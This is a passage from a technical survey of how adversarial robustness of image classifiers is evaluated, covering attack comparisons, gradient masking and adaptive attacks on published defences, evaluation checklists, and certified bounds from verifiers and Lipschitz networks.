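Replacing the cross-entropy with another loss lowers the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowers it by only 0.8 to 1.9. The loss therefore seems to matter far more than the algorithm.

However, three unusual networks account for about three quarters of the average gap between the cross-entropy and the margin. Auto-PGD left one of them with 85.58% accuracy when it used the cross-entropy and almost none when it used the margin. On the remaining 40 networks, the margin's advantage averages only about 1.2 points, close to the gain from a better algorithm. For the network with standard adversarial training, the cross-entropy even gave the lowest accuracy of the three losses.

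Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks where the extreme step of 2ε works best.

Le and colleagues give a more recent comparison that includes running times. They study adversaries with an average budget, who can perturb some images more than others, but the rows of their table with an infinite exponent use the ordinary fixed limit for each image. Those rows cover one ResNet-18 per dataset, with a limit of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Times are in minutes on one H100 GPU.

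| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 58.39% (5) | 33.55% (5) | 29.36% (7) |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 57.61% (5) | 28.85% (5) | 27.34% (7) |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% (2) | 27.90% (2) | 25.66% (5) |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% (104) | 27.68% (45) | 25.26% (50) |

The first two rows use the same algorithm and differ only in the loss. DLR lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 4.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on ImageNet. The drop is larger on the two datasets with more classes, which is consistent with the weakness of cross-entropy when there are many wrong classes, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

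The minimum-margin attack searches directly for the point with the lowest margin. It lowers the accuracy by another 1.0 to 1.7 points and takes less time than either version of Auto-PGD. Since it changes both the loss and the search procedure, the table can't show which change produced the gain.

AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy on every dataset, but by less than half a point, and it takes 10 to 52 times as long as the minimum-margin attack. On CIFAR-10 it runs for an extra 102 minutes and leaves 47 fewer of the 10,000 images still classified correctly. That difference is about the same as the standard error for a test set of this size, so an evaluator who wants a rough figure may reasonably stop at the faster attack. The extra time is more worthwhile for an unfamiliar defence, where one of the other attacks in AutoAttack may be the only one that works.

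### The same attack in two libraries

An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength. *AttackBench* (2024) tests implementations of gradient-based attacks on the same set of robust and ordinary networks. Every attack gets the same limited number of passes through the network, and the benchmark records the best perturbation found at any point in the run.

The benchmark scores an attack by plotting robust accuracy against ε and comparing the curve with the lowest accuracy that any attack in the collection achieved at each ε. An attack that matches this lower curve everywhere has an "optimality" of 100%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) summarises the results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Auto-PGD is consistently among the best attacks, along with σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD, but its optimality on CIFAR-10 is 90.9% in the AdvLib library and only 26% in the ART library.

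Cinà and colleagues say that such discrepancies often come from small details, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crash or mishandle class numbering. An evaluator should therefore test the code on a public network with a known result before relying on it for a new network. An estimate may be inexact even at 100% optimality, because the lower curve comes from other attacks, which may all miss the same errors.

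### Spending a fixed amount of computing time

Robust images take up most of the cost of an evaluation. An attacker can drop an image as soon as one attack breaks it, perhaps after a few steps, but an image that survives AutoAttack goes through about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. This suggests running the cheap attacks first:

1. Remove the images that the network already gets wrong, since they count as errors without any search.
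2. Run Auto-PGD for about 100 steps on the rest, with a loss based on the margin, and remove every image it breaks.
3. Attack the survivors one wrong class at a time, starting with the classes that have the highest logits.
4. Run an attack of a different kind, such as Square Attack, on the images that are left.
5. On a random sample of the remaining images, double the number of steps and add new random starts. If this still finds errors, extend it to all of them.

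Croce and Hein's results support trying more target classes before adding random starts. They compared Auto-PGD using the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts with the targeted version using nine target classes. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. It also used nearly twice as many steps, but on adversarially trained networks, adding steps to the untargeted attack rarely lowers accuracy that much. The untargeted version did better on most MNIST networks.

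Sampling can save more computing time. Suppose a two-minute attack leaves 5,601 of 10,000 images unbroken, as the minimum-margin attack did on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack would break 47 of those. Running AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 unbroken images would take about 20 minutes and break about eight. The evaluator would then estimate that AutoAttack could break 0.8% of all the unbroken images, and lower the robust accuracy from 56.0% to about 55.6%, with a standard error of less than 0.2 points. This estimate is no longer a strict upper bound, because the sample may contain too many vulnerable images by chance.

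An evaluator comparing many networks has to decide which ones to attack thoroughly. Huang and colleagues needed 2.15 GPU-hours to run 10-step PGD on their 42 networks and 41.03 to run 200 steps. They asked whether the short attack could reveal which networks would collapse under the long one. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict how much more accuracy a network would lose by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006).

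A quantity called drift was much more useful, with a rank correlation of 0.811. Drift is how much further PGD lowers the margin than a single gradient step does, divided by the drop that a linear approximation at the original input predicts. High drift means that PGD kept lowering the margin as it moved away from the path of the first step, so more steps would probably have lowered it further. If an evaluator had time to test only 11 networks thoroughly, picking those with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Picking the 11 with the highest accuracy under the short attack would have found five, barely more than the four or five expected from a random choice.

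*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a reduced version of AutoAttack and argues that comparisons between networks remain fair because every network faced the same settings. That holds only if a weaker attack raises every network's accuracy by about the same amount, and the effect differed widely between ViT-B/16 and DINO ViT-S/16.

### Current standings and stronger attacks

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 robust models on RobustBench in four categories. MeanSparse led the main CIFAR-10 category, where average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The averages in the other categories were 76.36% for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, 32.12% for CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 46.69% for ImageNet at 4/255. The newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard has slowed.

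As noted earlier, an attack stronger than AutoAttack puts MeanSparse below the network it modifies. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes the modification, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training, and reports results under PGD with 50 steps. The other figures come from RobustBench:

| Attack | Original network | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.36% | 78.21% |
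| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| Strongest attack on record | 73.71% | 73.10% |

Under PGD and AutoAttack, the modification appears to add 1.5 to 2 points of robustness. One plausible explanation for the reversal is that the modification makes errors harder for standard attacks to find but does not remove them.

The gap between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack can also be much larger than it is here. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a fast single-step method and measured a robust accuracy of 51.31% with PGD but 42.43% with AutoAttack, a gap of almost 9 points.

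AutoAttack can be improved, particularly when there are many classes, since it targets only nine of them. It picks the incorrect classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead ranks classes by dividing each one's logit gap by the size of the gap's gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary with that class. A class with a low logit can be a better target if its logit rises quickly as the image changes. With these targets and a standard Auto-PGD search, MALT found adversarial examples for more images than AutoAttack did on every robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet network in the comparison.

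## Checking whether a high robust accuracy comes from a weak attack

When an attack finds few errors, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak, and the robust accuracy alone doesn't show which. Better attacks have repeatedly reduced published robust accuracies of 50% or more to nearly zero, and evaluators have developed checks based on those failures.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap R − R″ between the true adversarial risk R and the risk R″ that the attack measures. Nobody knows R for a real network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity, because the risk it measures cannot exceed R. If one attack measures a risk of 25% and another measures 90%, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points. No attack can give an upper bound, because every attack tried so far may have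 missed the same errors.

### How gradients become useless

A model with gradient masking makes errors on inputs the adversary can reach, but an attack that follows its gradients does not find them. Suppose we keep the earlier linear classifier with w = (2, −1), the input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.6, but first round each coordinate to the nearest tenth. Rounding removes small changes, so the gradient at the input is (0, 0) and PGD never moves. But rounding does not change the worst point, (0.4, 1.1), and the classifier still gets it wrong.

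Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, handle non-differentiable steps like this one with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient as if the non-differentiable step were a similar smooth function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. In the example, this gives the gradient (2, −1), and a single attack step of 0.6 reaches the error.

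Some defences make the gradient noisy by randomly resizing the image or switching off units before each prediction, so each gradient is computed on a slightly different network. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random draws. Averaging 100 independent draws makes the noise ten times smaller.

Other defences clean up the image with a long computation before classifying it. The gradient must pass back through every step of that computation. If each step shrinks the gradient by a fifth, a hundred steps shrink it by a factor of about five billion, and if each step enlarges it by a quarter, it grows by the same factor. BPDA can help here too, as can a gradient-free attack.

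Rounding can also erase the gradient when outputs saturate, as happens with the cross-entropy when predictions are very confident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. Mathematically this does nothing, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

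A network can mask its gradients without any of these features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models. Training against a single-step attack can also cause masking.

### Five defences under stronger attacks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues retested five published defences on 1,000 random images each, except for PixelDefend, which they tested on 100 because it was so slow. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Their attacks used the margin as the loss, started at a random point and ran for at most 100 steps. Where the gradient was missing or useless, they used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

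| Defence | Earlier attack | Robust accuracy | New attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Images made to fool the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Images made to fool 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradient steps with fresh random patterns | Under 1% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts images towards more probable ones (CIFAR-10) | One gradient step on the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | Under 10% |
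| Guided denoiser, a network that cleans images (ImageNet) | Images made to fool the undefended network | 75% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together | 0% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The denoiser has the largest gap, and gradient masking does not explain it because the denoiser is an ordinary smooth network. Its developers had tested it only with images made to attack the classifier alone. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, but none of them were designed with knowledge of the defence. Obscurity can therefore arise simply because the tests omit attacks designed against the defence itself.

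The PixelDefend figure is rough because 100 images give a standard error of about 3 points. But Athalye and colleagues cut the same defence's accuracy to 9% with BPDA, a very different attack, so the collapse in accuracy is not in doubt.

Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector that rejects improbable images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 99.7% of the images that ordinary PGD had altered. It caught none when the attack optimized images to be probable as well as misclassified.

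Of the five, only adversarial training held up against SPSA. On 0.2% of the images, SPSA found an error that PGD had missed. SPSA found errors on 49% of the images, so PGD had missed about one in 245 of those errors. If PGD had missed the same share of all errors, its estimate of the risk would be only about 0.2 percentage points too low.

That calculation assumes that the errors SPSA finds are typical, but they are probably the easy ones. SPSA found fewer errors than PGD overall, and it tries to maximize the same loss using an estimate of the same gradient, so both attacks could miss the same difficult images. Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive". Croce and Hein later measured 44.83% with PGD on a network with standard adversarial training, though it may not be the same network. A correction of about 2 points would be unsurprising, and it would be much smaller than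 the drops for the other four.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers had argued without a proof that the defences were robust to an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks beat six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy reported for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, though it needs a lot of compute for large models and protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training.

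One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The accuracy was probably this low because the developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

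Developers responded by designing attacks against their own defences. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues then picked 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for all defences, but they did not select any for having failed.

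One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps after tiny changes to the image. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

Another defence, which had no masking, used one detector for each class and predicted the class with the highest score. Its developers' attack had loss error because it maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which an attack can raise without changing the prediction by raising all the scores equally. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn, and compared its score with the others, reduced the measured robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

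Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with language-model agents, which broke at most 21% of real defences. The agent that did best on textbook-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones. Language models have since become far better at programming, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

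### The checks in order

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects the lessons of such failures in a checklist, and Pintor and colleagues turned several of these lessons into automatic tests. It makes sense to look first for faults that would make the later checks meaningless.

1. Save the altered images and score them with a separate program. If any image lies outside the perturbation set, the measured risk may be too high. If the attack passed through an error but returned a correctly classified image, the measured risk is too low. This check cannot reveal errors that the attack never reached.

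2. Compute the loss and its gradient several times on about ten images. A zero gradient or an error message suggests a non-differentiable step or saturation, and a loss that varies at a fixed point shows randomness. Pintor and colleagues also sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, and flag the image if the loss there differs by 10% or more on average. A smooth gradient that leads to a harmless point passes this check.

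3. Increase ε until the attack has to succeed. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can beat 10% on ten equally common classes. At a limit of 1 every image is within reach, and accuracy should be zero unless the classifier always gives the same answer. A higher accuracy means that the search is failing. Accuracy should also never rise as ε grows. An attack can pass this check and still miss errors at small ε, where they are much rarer.

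4. Plot the loss against the number of steps. It should rise and then level off. Large swings suggest noise or steps that are too long. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far, and treat the search as unfinished if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. A loss can also rise smoothly to a harmless peak, so this check misses loss error.

5. Double the number of steps, and add random starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original search was too short. In *MemLoss* (2025), robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000, which is a clear pass. But an attack with a zero gradient passes perfectly, because it stays in the same place however long it runs.

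6. Compare the attack, image by image, with ones that should be weaker: a single gradient step, random noise, a gradient-free search, and images made for a similar network. If a weaker attack finds many errors that the main attack missed, the gradients are probably masked. Thermometer encoding gave this warning, since images made for another network left 67% accuracy when the direct attack left 80%. The comparison misses errors that defeat both kinds of attack, which is common with randomised models.

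7. Plant errors and see whether the attack finds them. A test by Zimmermann and colleagues replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every input has an error nearby. Any failure is then the attack's fault. This misses masking in the original last layer, which the test has removed.

In the sixth check, a gradient-free attack's failure is informative only if the attack had enough computation. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps against an undefended ImageNet network. The network's accuracy was 29% with 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. An evaluator who stopped at 256 could have mistaken a completely vulnerable network for a partly robust one.

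Randomised classifiers make some errors by chance, and an evaluator can mistake these for successful attacks. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered images this way 5% to 10% of the time. If each prediction is wrong with probability 5%, and the evaluator counts any error along an attack's path of 100 points as a success, the attack will appear to succeed on 99% of images even if it never finds a damaging change. The evaluator should instead let the attack choose one final image, then classify that image repeatedly with fresh randomness. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

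### How far to trust the results

The check with a large ε does raise warnings in practice. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read ballots, one iterative attack left accuracy at 16% even when it could change every pixel by its full range. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on ten images for each of six respected robust models, and some attacks failed on each model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But a failed check does not show how wrong the estimate is at the usual ε.

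That seems too strong for the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled data. The unlimited attacks failed on three or four of its ten images, yet several attacks give similar estimates of its robust accuracy, about 60% at 8/255. The unlimited attacks failed on only two images for a model trained with MMA, but on a network trained that way, AutoAttack has found errors on at least 7 more images per hundred than single attacks did. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of the missing risk.

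Pintor and colleagues also tried their indicators on seven defences with known evaluation errors, using 100 images each. At least one indicator flagged every faulty evaluation, and none flagged the evaluations of an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. The middle column below gives the better of Auto-PGD's results with the cross-entropy and DLR losses.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original | Auto-PGD | After repair |
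|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated outputs | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Jagged loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Randomness | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise | Tiny gradients, not rescaled | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
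| Deep neural rejection | Tiny gradients, not rescaled | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes were enough for defences whose original attacks had stopped too early or moved too little. They did not handle randomness, jagged losses or non-differentiable steps, which needed changes specific to each defence.

The indicators did well at detecting failures that researchers already understood, which is easier than detecting a new kind. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the indicators fires. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues make the same objection to the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Most of those signs appear in the third and sixth checks.

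Developers still use these signs as a pass-or-fail test. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defence passes all five, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) offers similar checks as evidence against masking. Passing rules out some crude failures, but it is much weaker evidence of robustness than an unsuccessful attack by a serious method designed for that defence.

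### Recent collapses

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It looked convincing because its robust accuracy was high under AutoAttack, and because unlimited attacks turned blank images into recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that its gradients were useful.

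Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two warning signs. A plot of the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes, and the original attack found only 60% of the planted errors in the seventh check. They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing it on 100 images per dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
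|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Switching to the copy lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, more than any other change to the attack. It helped because the defence's rule for combining predictions masked the gradients, and images made for the copy also fooled the real defence. The last stage lowered the accuracy by another 16.2 points without introducing a new idea.

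The first version of this re-evaluation also had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times larger than allowed. One of the defence's developers found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend scoring saved images with a separate script, as in the first check.

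Stronger attacks have also greatly reduced the robust accuracy reported for diffusion purification. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the adversary's changes too. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole process, averaged them over the randomness and measured 55.96%. For a similar defence called GDMP, accuracy fell from 90.10% to 40.97%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation of DiffPure that gave 45.83%.

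*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and measures their size by perceptual similarity, without the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. The result shows a serious weakness, but it cannot replace the 45.83% because it applies to a different perturbation set.

Some defences survive closer testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked classifiers that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One compression method showed classic gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, while two that produce realistic-looking reconstructions lost little accuracy. At ε = 16/255, though, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes beat one with the true gradients, which suggests that masking can increase with ε. Evaluators should therefore repeat the checks at every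 ε for which they report a result.

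## Bounding the risk from above with certificates

A certificate proves that the classifier is right at every point of an input's perturbation set. Certificates can therefore limit how many errors an attack missed, which no check on the attack can do. The linear classifier at the start had such a proof, because its margin was at least 0.3 across the whole square at ε = 0.4, but these proofs are rarely so easy to get for neural networks.

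### Two bounds on the same number

Suppose attacks leave 55% of the test images unbroken, and a verifier, a program that searches for certificates, proves 40% safe. The 45% that the attacks broke certainly count towards R, and the certified 40% certainly do not. The other 15% could go either way, so

45% ≤ R ≤ 60%

The adversarial risk R is at least the share of inputs broken and at most one minus the share certified. Here the attack's estimate R″ is 45% and the certificates bound R at 60%, so the estimate's approximation error is at most 15 points. No attack can provide this upper limit on obscurity.

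The width of the gap between the bounds does not show whether the attack or the verifier is responsible. An undecided image may be safe even though the verifier could not prove it, or some perturbation that the attack missed may cause an error. If the attack breaks an image that the verifier certified, one of the two programs has a bug. Both bounds cover only the tested images, so as estimates of the true risk they also have sampling error.

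### Why cheap bounds are loose

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the verifier that needs the least computation. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the margin. If the computed range for the margin is entirely positive, the input is safe.

Take a network whose margin is

0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

where two separate but identical units compute the two ReLUs, and x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 0.5. IBP finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and takes the worst combination, 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. That combination would need x to be 1 for the second unit and at most 0 for the first. IBP allows it because it keeps only the ranges and drops the fact that both units share an input. The bound is valid but useless, and a negative bound like this is no evidence of an error.

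One remedy is to split the problem on the sign of x. If x is negative, both ReLUs are 0 and the margin is 0.5. If x is positive, both ReLUs equal x, but plain intervals still give a lower bound of −0.5 because x ranges from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore also has to keep x as a variable instead of replacing it with its range. The margin is then 0.5 + x − x = 0.5 in this case too, which certifies the input.

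Linear relaxation keeps such expressions even where the sign is unsettled. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line sx, for any slope s from 0 to 1. Putting the lower line in for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

margin ≥ 0.5 + sx − (x + 1)/2 = (s − ½)x

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 |
| Intervals, split at x = 0 | −0.5 |
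| Linear bounds, slope s = 0 or 1 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds, best slope s = ½ | 0 |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 0 | 0.5 |

Choosing the slope well raises the lower bound on the margin by 0.5, but the resulting bound of 0 still allows a tie, so the split is necessary.

### Exact solvers

Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier computes a linear bound, and if the bound is not positive, it picks a unit whose sign is unsettled and treats the two cases separately. It repeats this until every case has a positive bound or it finds a real error. Because k unsettled units can produce as many as 2ᵏ cases, evaluators set a time limit and count the inputs that exceed it as undecided.

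Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. For the example, with y standing for ReLU(x), the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ a, y ≤ x + 1 − a

where the switch a must be 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. If a could take any value in between, the constraints would describe the linear relaxation again. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints and finds 0.5.

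A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set needs no binary variable, so solving time depends more on how many ReLUs have inputs that can change sign than on the size of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares two digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, each with 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained with a method designed to help verification and had an average of 121 such ReLUs per image. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The other was trained adversarially and had 546, and the solver took 136 seconds.

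### How many errors PGD missed

The four MNIST networks with exactly known risk, where PGD's estimate was 0.27 to 9.76 points too low, also had 4,804 ReLUs each. Checking all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors. The same paper reports results for other networks, including several where the solver ran out of time on some images:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Risk found by PGD | Errors found by the solver | Upper bound on R |
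|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 400 | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| MNIST, certified training | 500 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| MNIST, certified training | 48,064 | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 6,244 | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

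For the largest network, PGD's estimate was too low by somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1 points. For the one with 500 ReLUs, it was too low by at least 2.9 points and perhaps by 19. The verifier probably accounts for much of that range. Setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero cut the upper bound to 18.26%, while the share of errors the solver found barely rose, to 15.03%. (Strictly this is a different network, but its ordinary error rate was almost the same.)

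These gaps may not carry over to the networks on the leaderboards. Most of the networks in the table were trained to be easy to verify, and a network that is hard to verify may also be hard to attack. On the other hand, the attack was ordinary PGD, and AutoAttack would probably have missed fewer errors.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example rather than the risk. Their digit classifier had fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss to find a nearby image that the classifier assigned to that class. They then used the Reluplex verifier to find, to within 0.001, the size of the smallest change that would produce that misclassification.

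Under the ℓ∞ norm, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases for an ordinary network and 81 for an adversarially trained one. In those cases, the attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than the minimum. In some, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and random starts did not help much. Evaluators who rely on restarts may therefore miss smaller adversarial changes, though these results come from only ten images.

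The experiment also tested adversarial training as a defence. In the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, this training raised the average minimum change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can reverse the finding for those cases, so Carlini and colleagues could rule out, at this small scale, that adversarial training merely hides errors from gradient attacks.

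### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's latest yearly contest, which ended in July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and improves the slopes of the bounds by gradient ascent. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers describe as "vibe-coded", came a close second.

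Verification is hard in the worst case, but tools can evidently solve many moderate cases, and several tasks that once seemed difficult are now routine. The top three tools settled all 186 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, within a limit of about two minutes per question. Some of these questions originally took days. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the hardness proofs do, and four tools decided all 100 formulas correctly.

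α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties let the adversary change only a single pixel, so this is far from certifying the network at the usual limits. On CIFAR-100 networks with about 20 layers, the tool settled 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. The tool's own developers had proposed this benchmark and removed the images that a quick bound could certify.

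Transformers remain harder to certify. On the transformer benchmark, which uses CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two or three layers and an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 images safe. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200. But the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed the benchmark, had removed the images on which PGD found an error in 1,000 restarts, so a program that always answered "safe" might also have scored full marks. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be sound, but this benchmark can't confirm that.

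A certificate is reliable only if the program that issues it is correct. On one benchmark with planted errors that PGD tends to miss, α,β-CROWN was penalised for one of 60 answers and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, for eight. Rounding can also make a certificate wrong, since many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. If the proven margin is barely above zero, even a small discrepancy may matter, whereas a margin of at least 0.3 leaves room for one. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check among their long-term goals.

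These tools can run out of time even on networks trained to be verifiable. For another benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each. The verifier left 2,994 images undecided, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. On one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it certified 60.28% of images and left 14.33% undecided, so R lies between 25.4% and 39.7%.

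### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

Some classifiers provide a certificate by design because their layers cannot stretch distances, which puts a known limit, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast any logit can change. If an ℓ∞ change of size ε moves each logit by at most ε, the margin can fall by at most 2ε. Any correctly classified input with a margin above 2ε is therefore safe from such changes, and the evaluator can check the margin by running the network once.

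*LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to networks with a billion parameters, at ℓ2 limits of 36/255 to 108/255, all below the 0.5 usual for attacks on CIFAR-10. As models trained with extra generated data grew further, their ordinary accuracy kept improving but their certified accuracy fell.

A certificate applies only to its own norm and limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) certifies one CIFAR-10 network on 70.6% of images at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255. An attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced the same network's accuracy to 21.0%. The two results are consistent because the largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has a limit of only about 0.65/255.

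### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the evaluator's network, not the network itself. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be of any size.

Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share can fall most if a flat boundary separates the "cat" region from the rest and the shift is straight towards it. In that case the new share is

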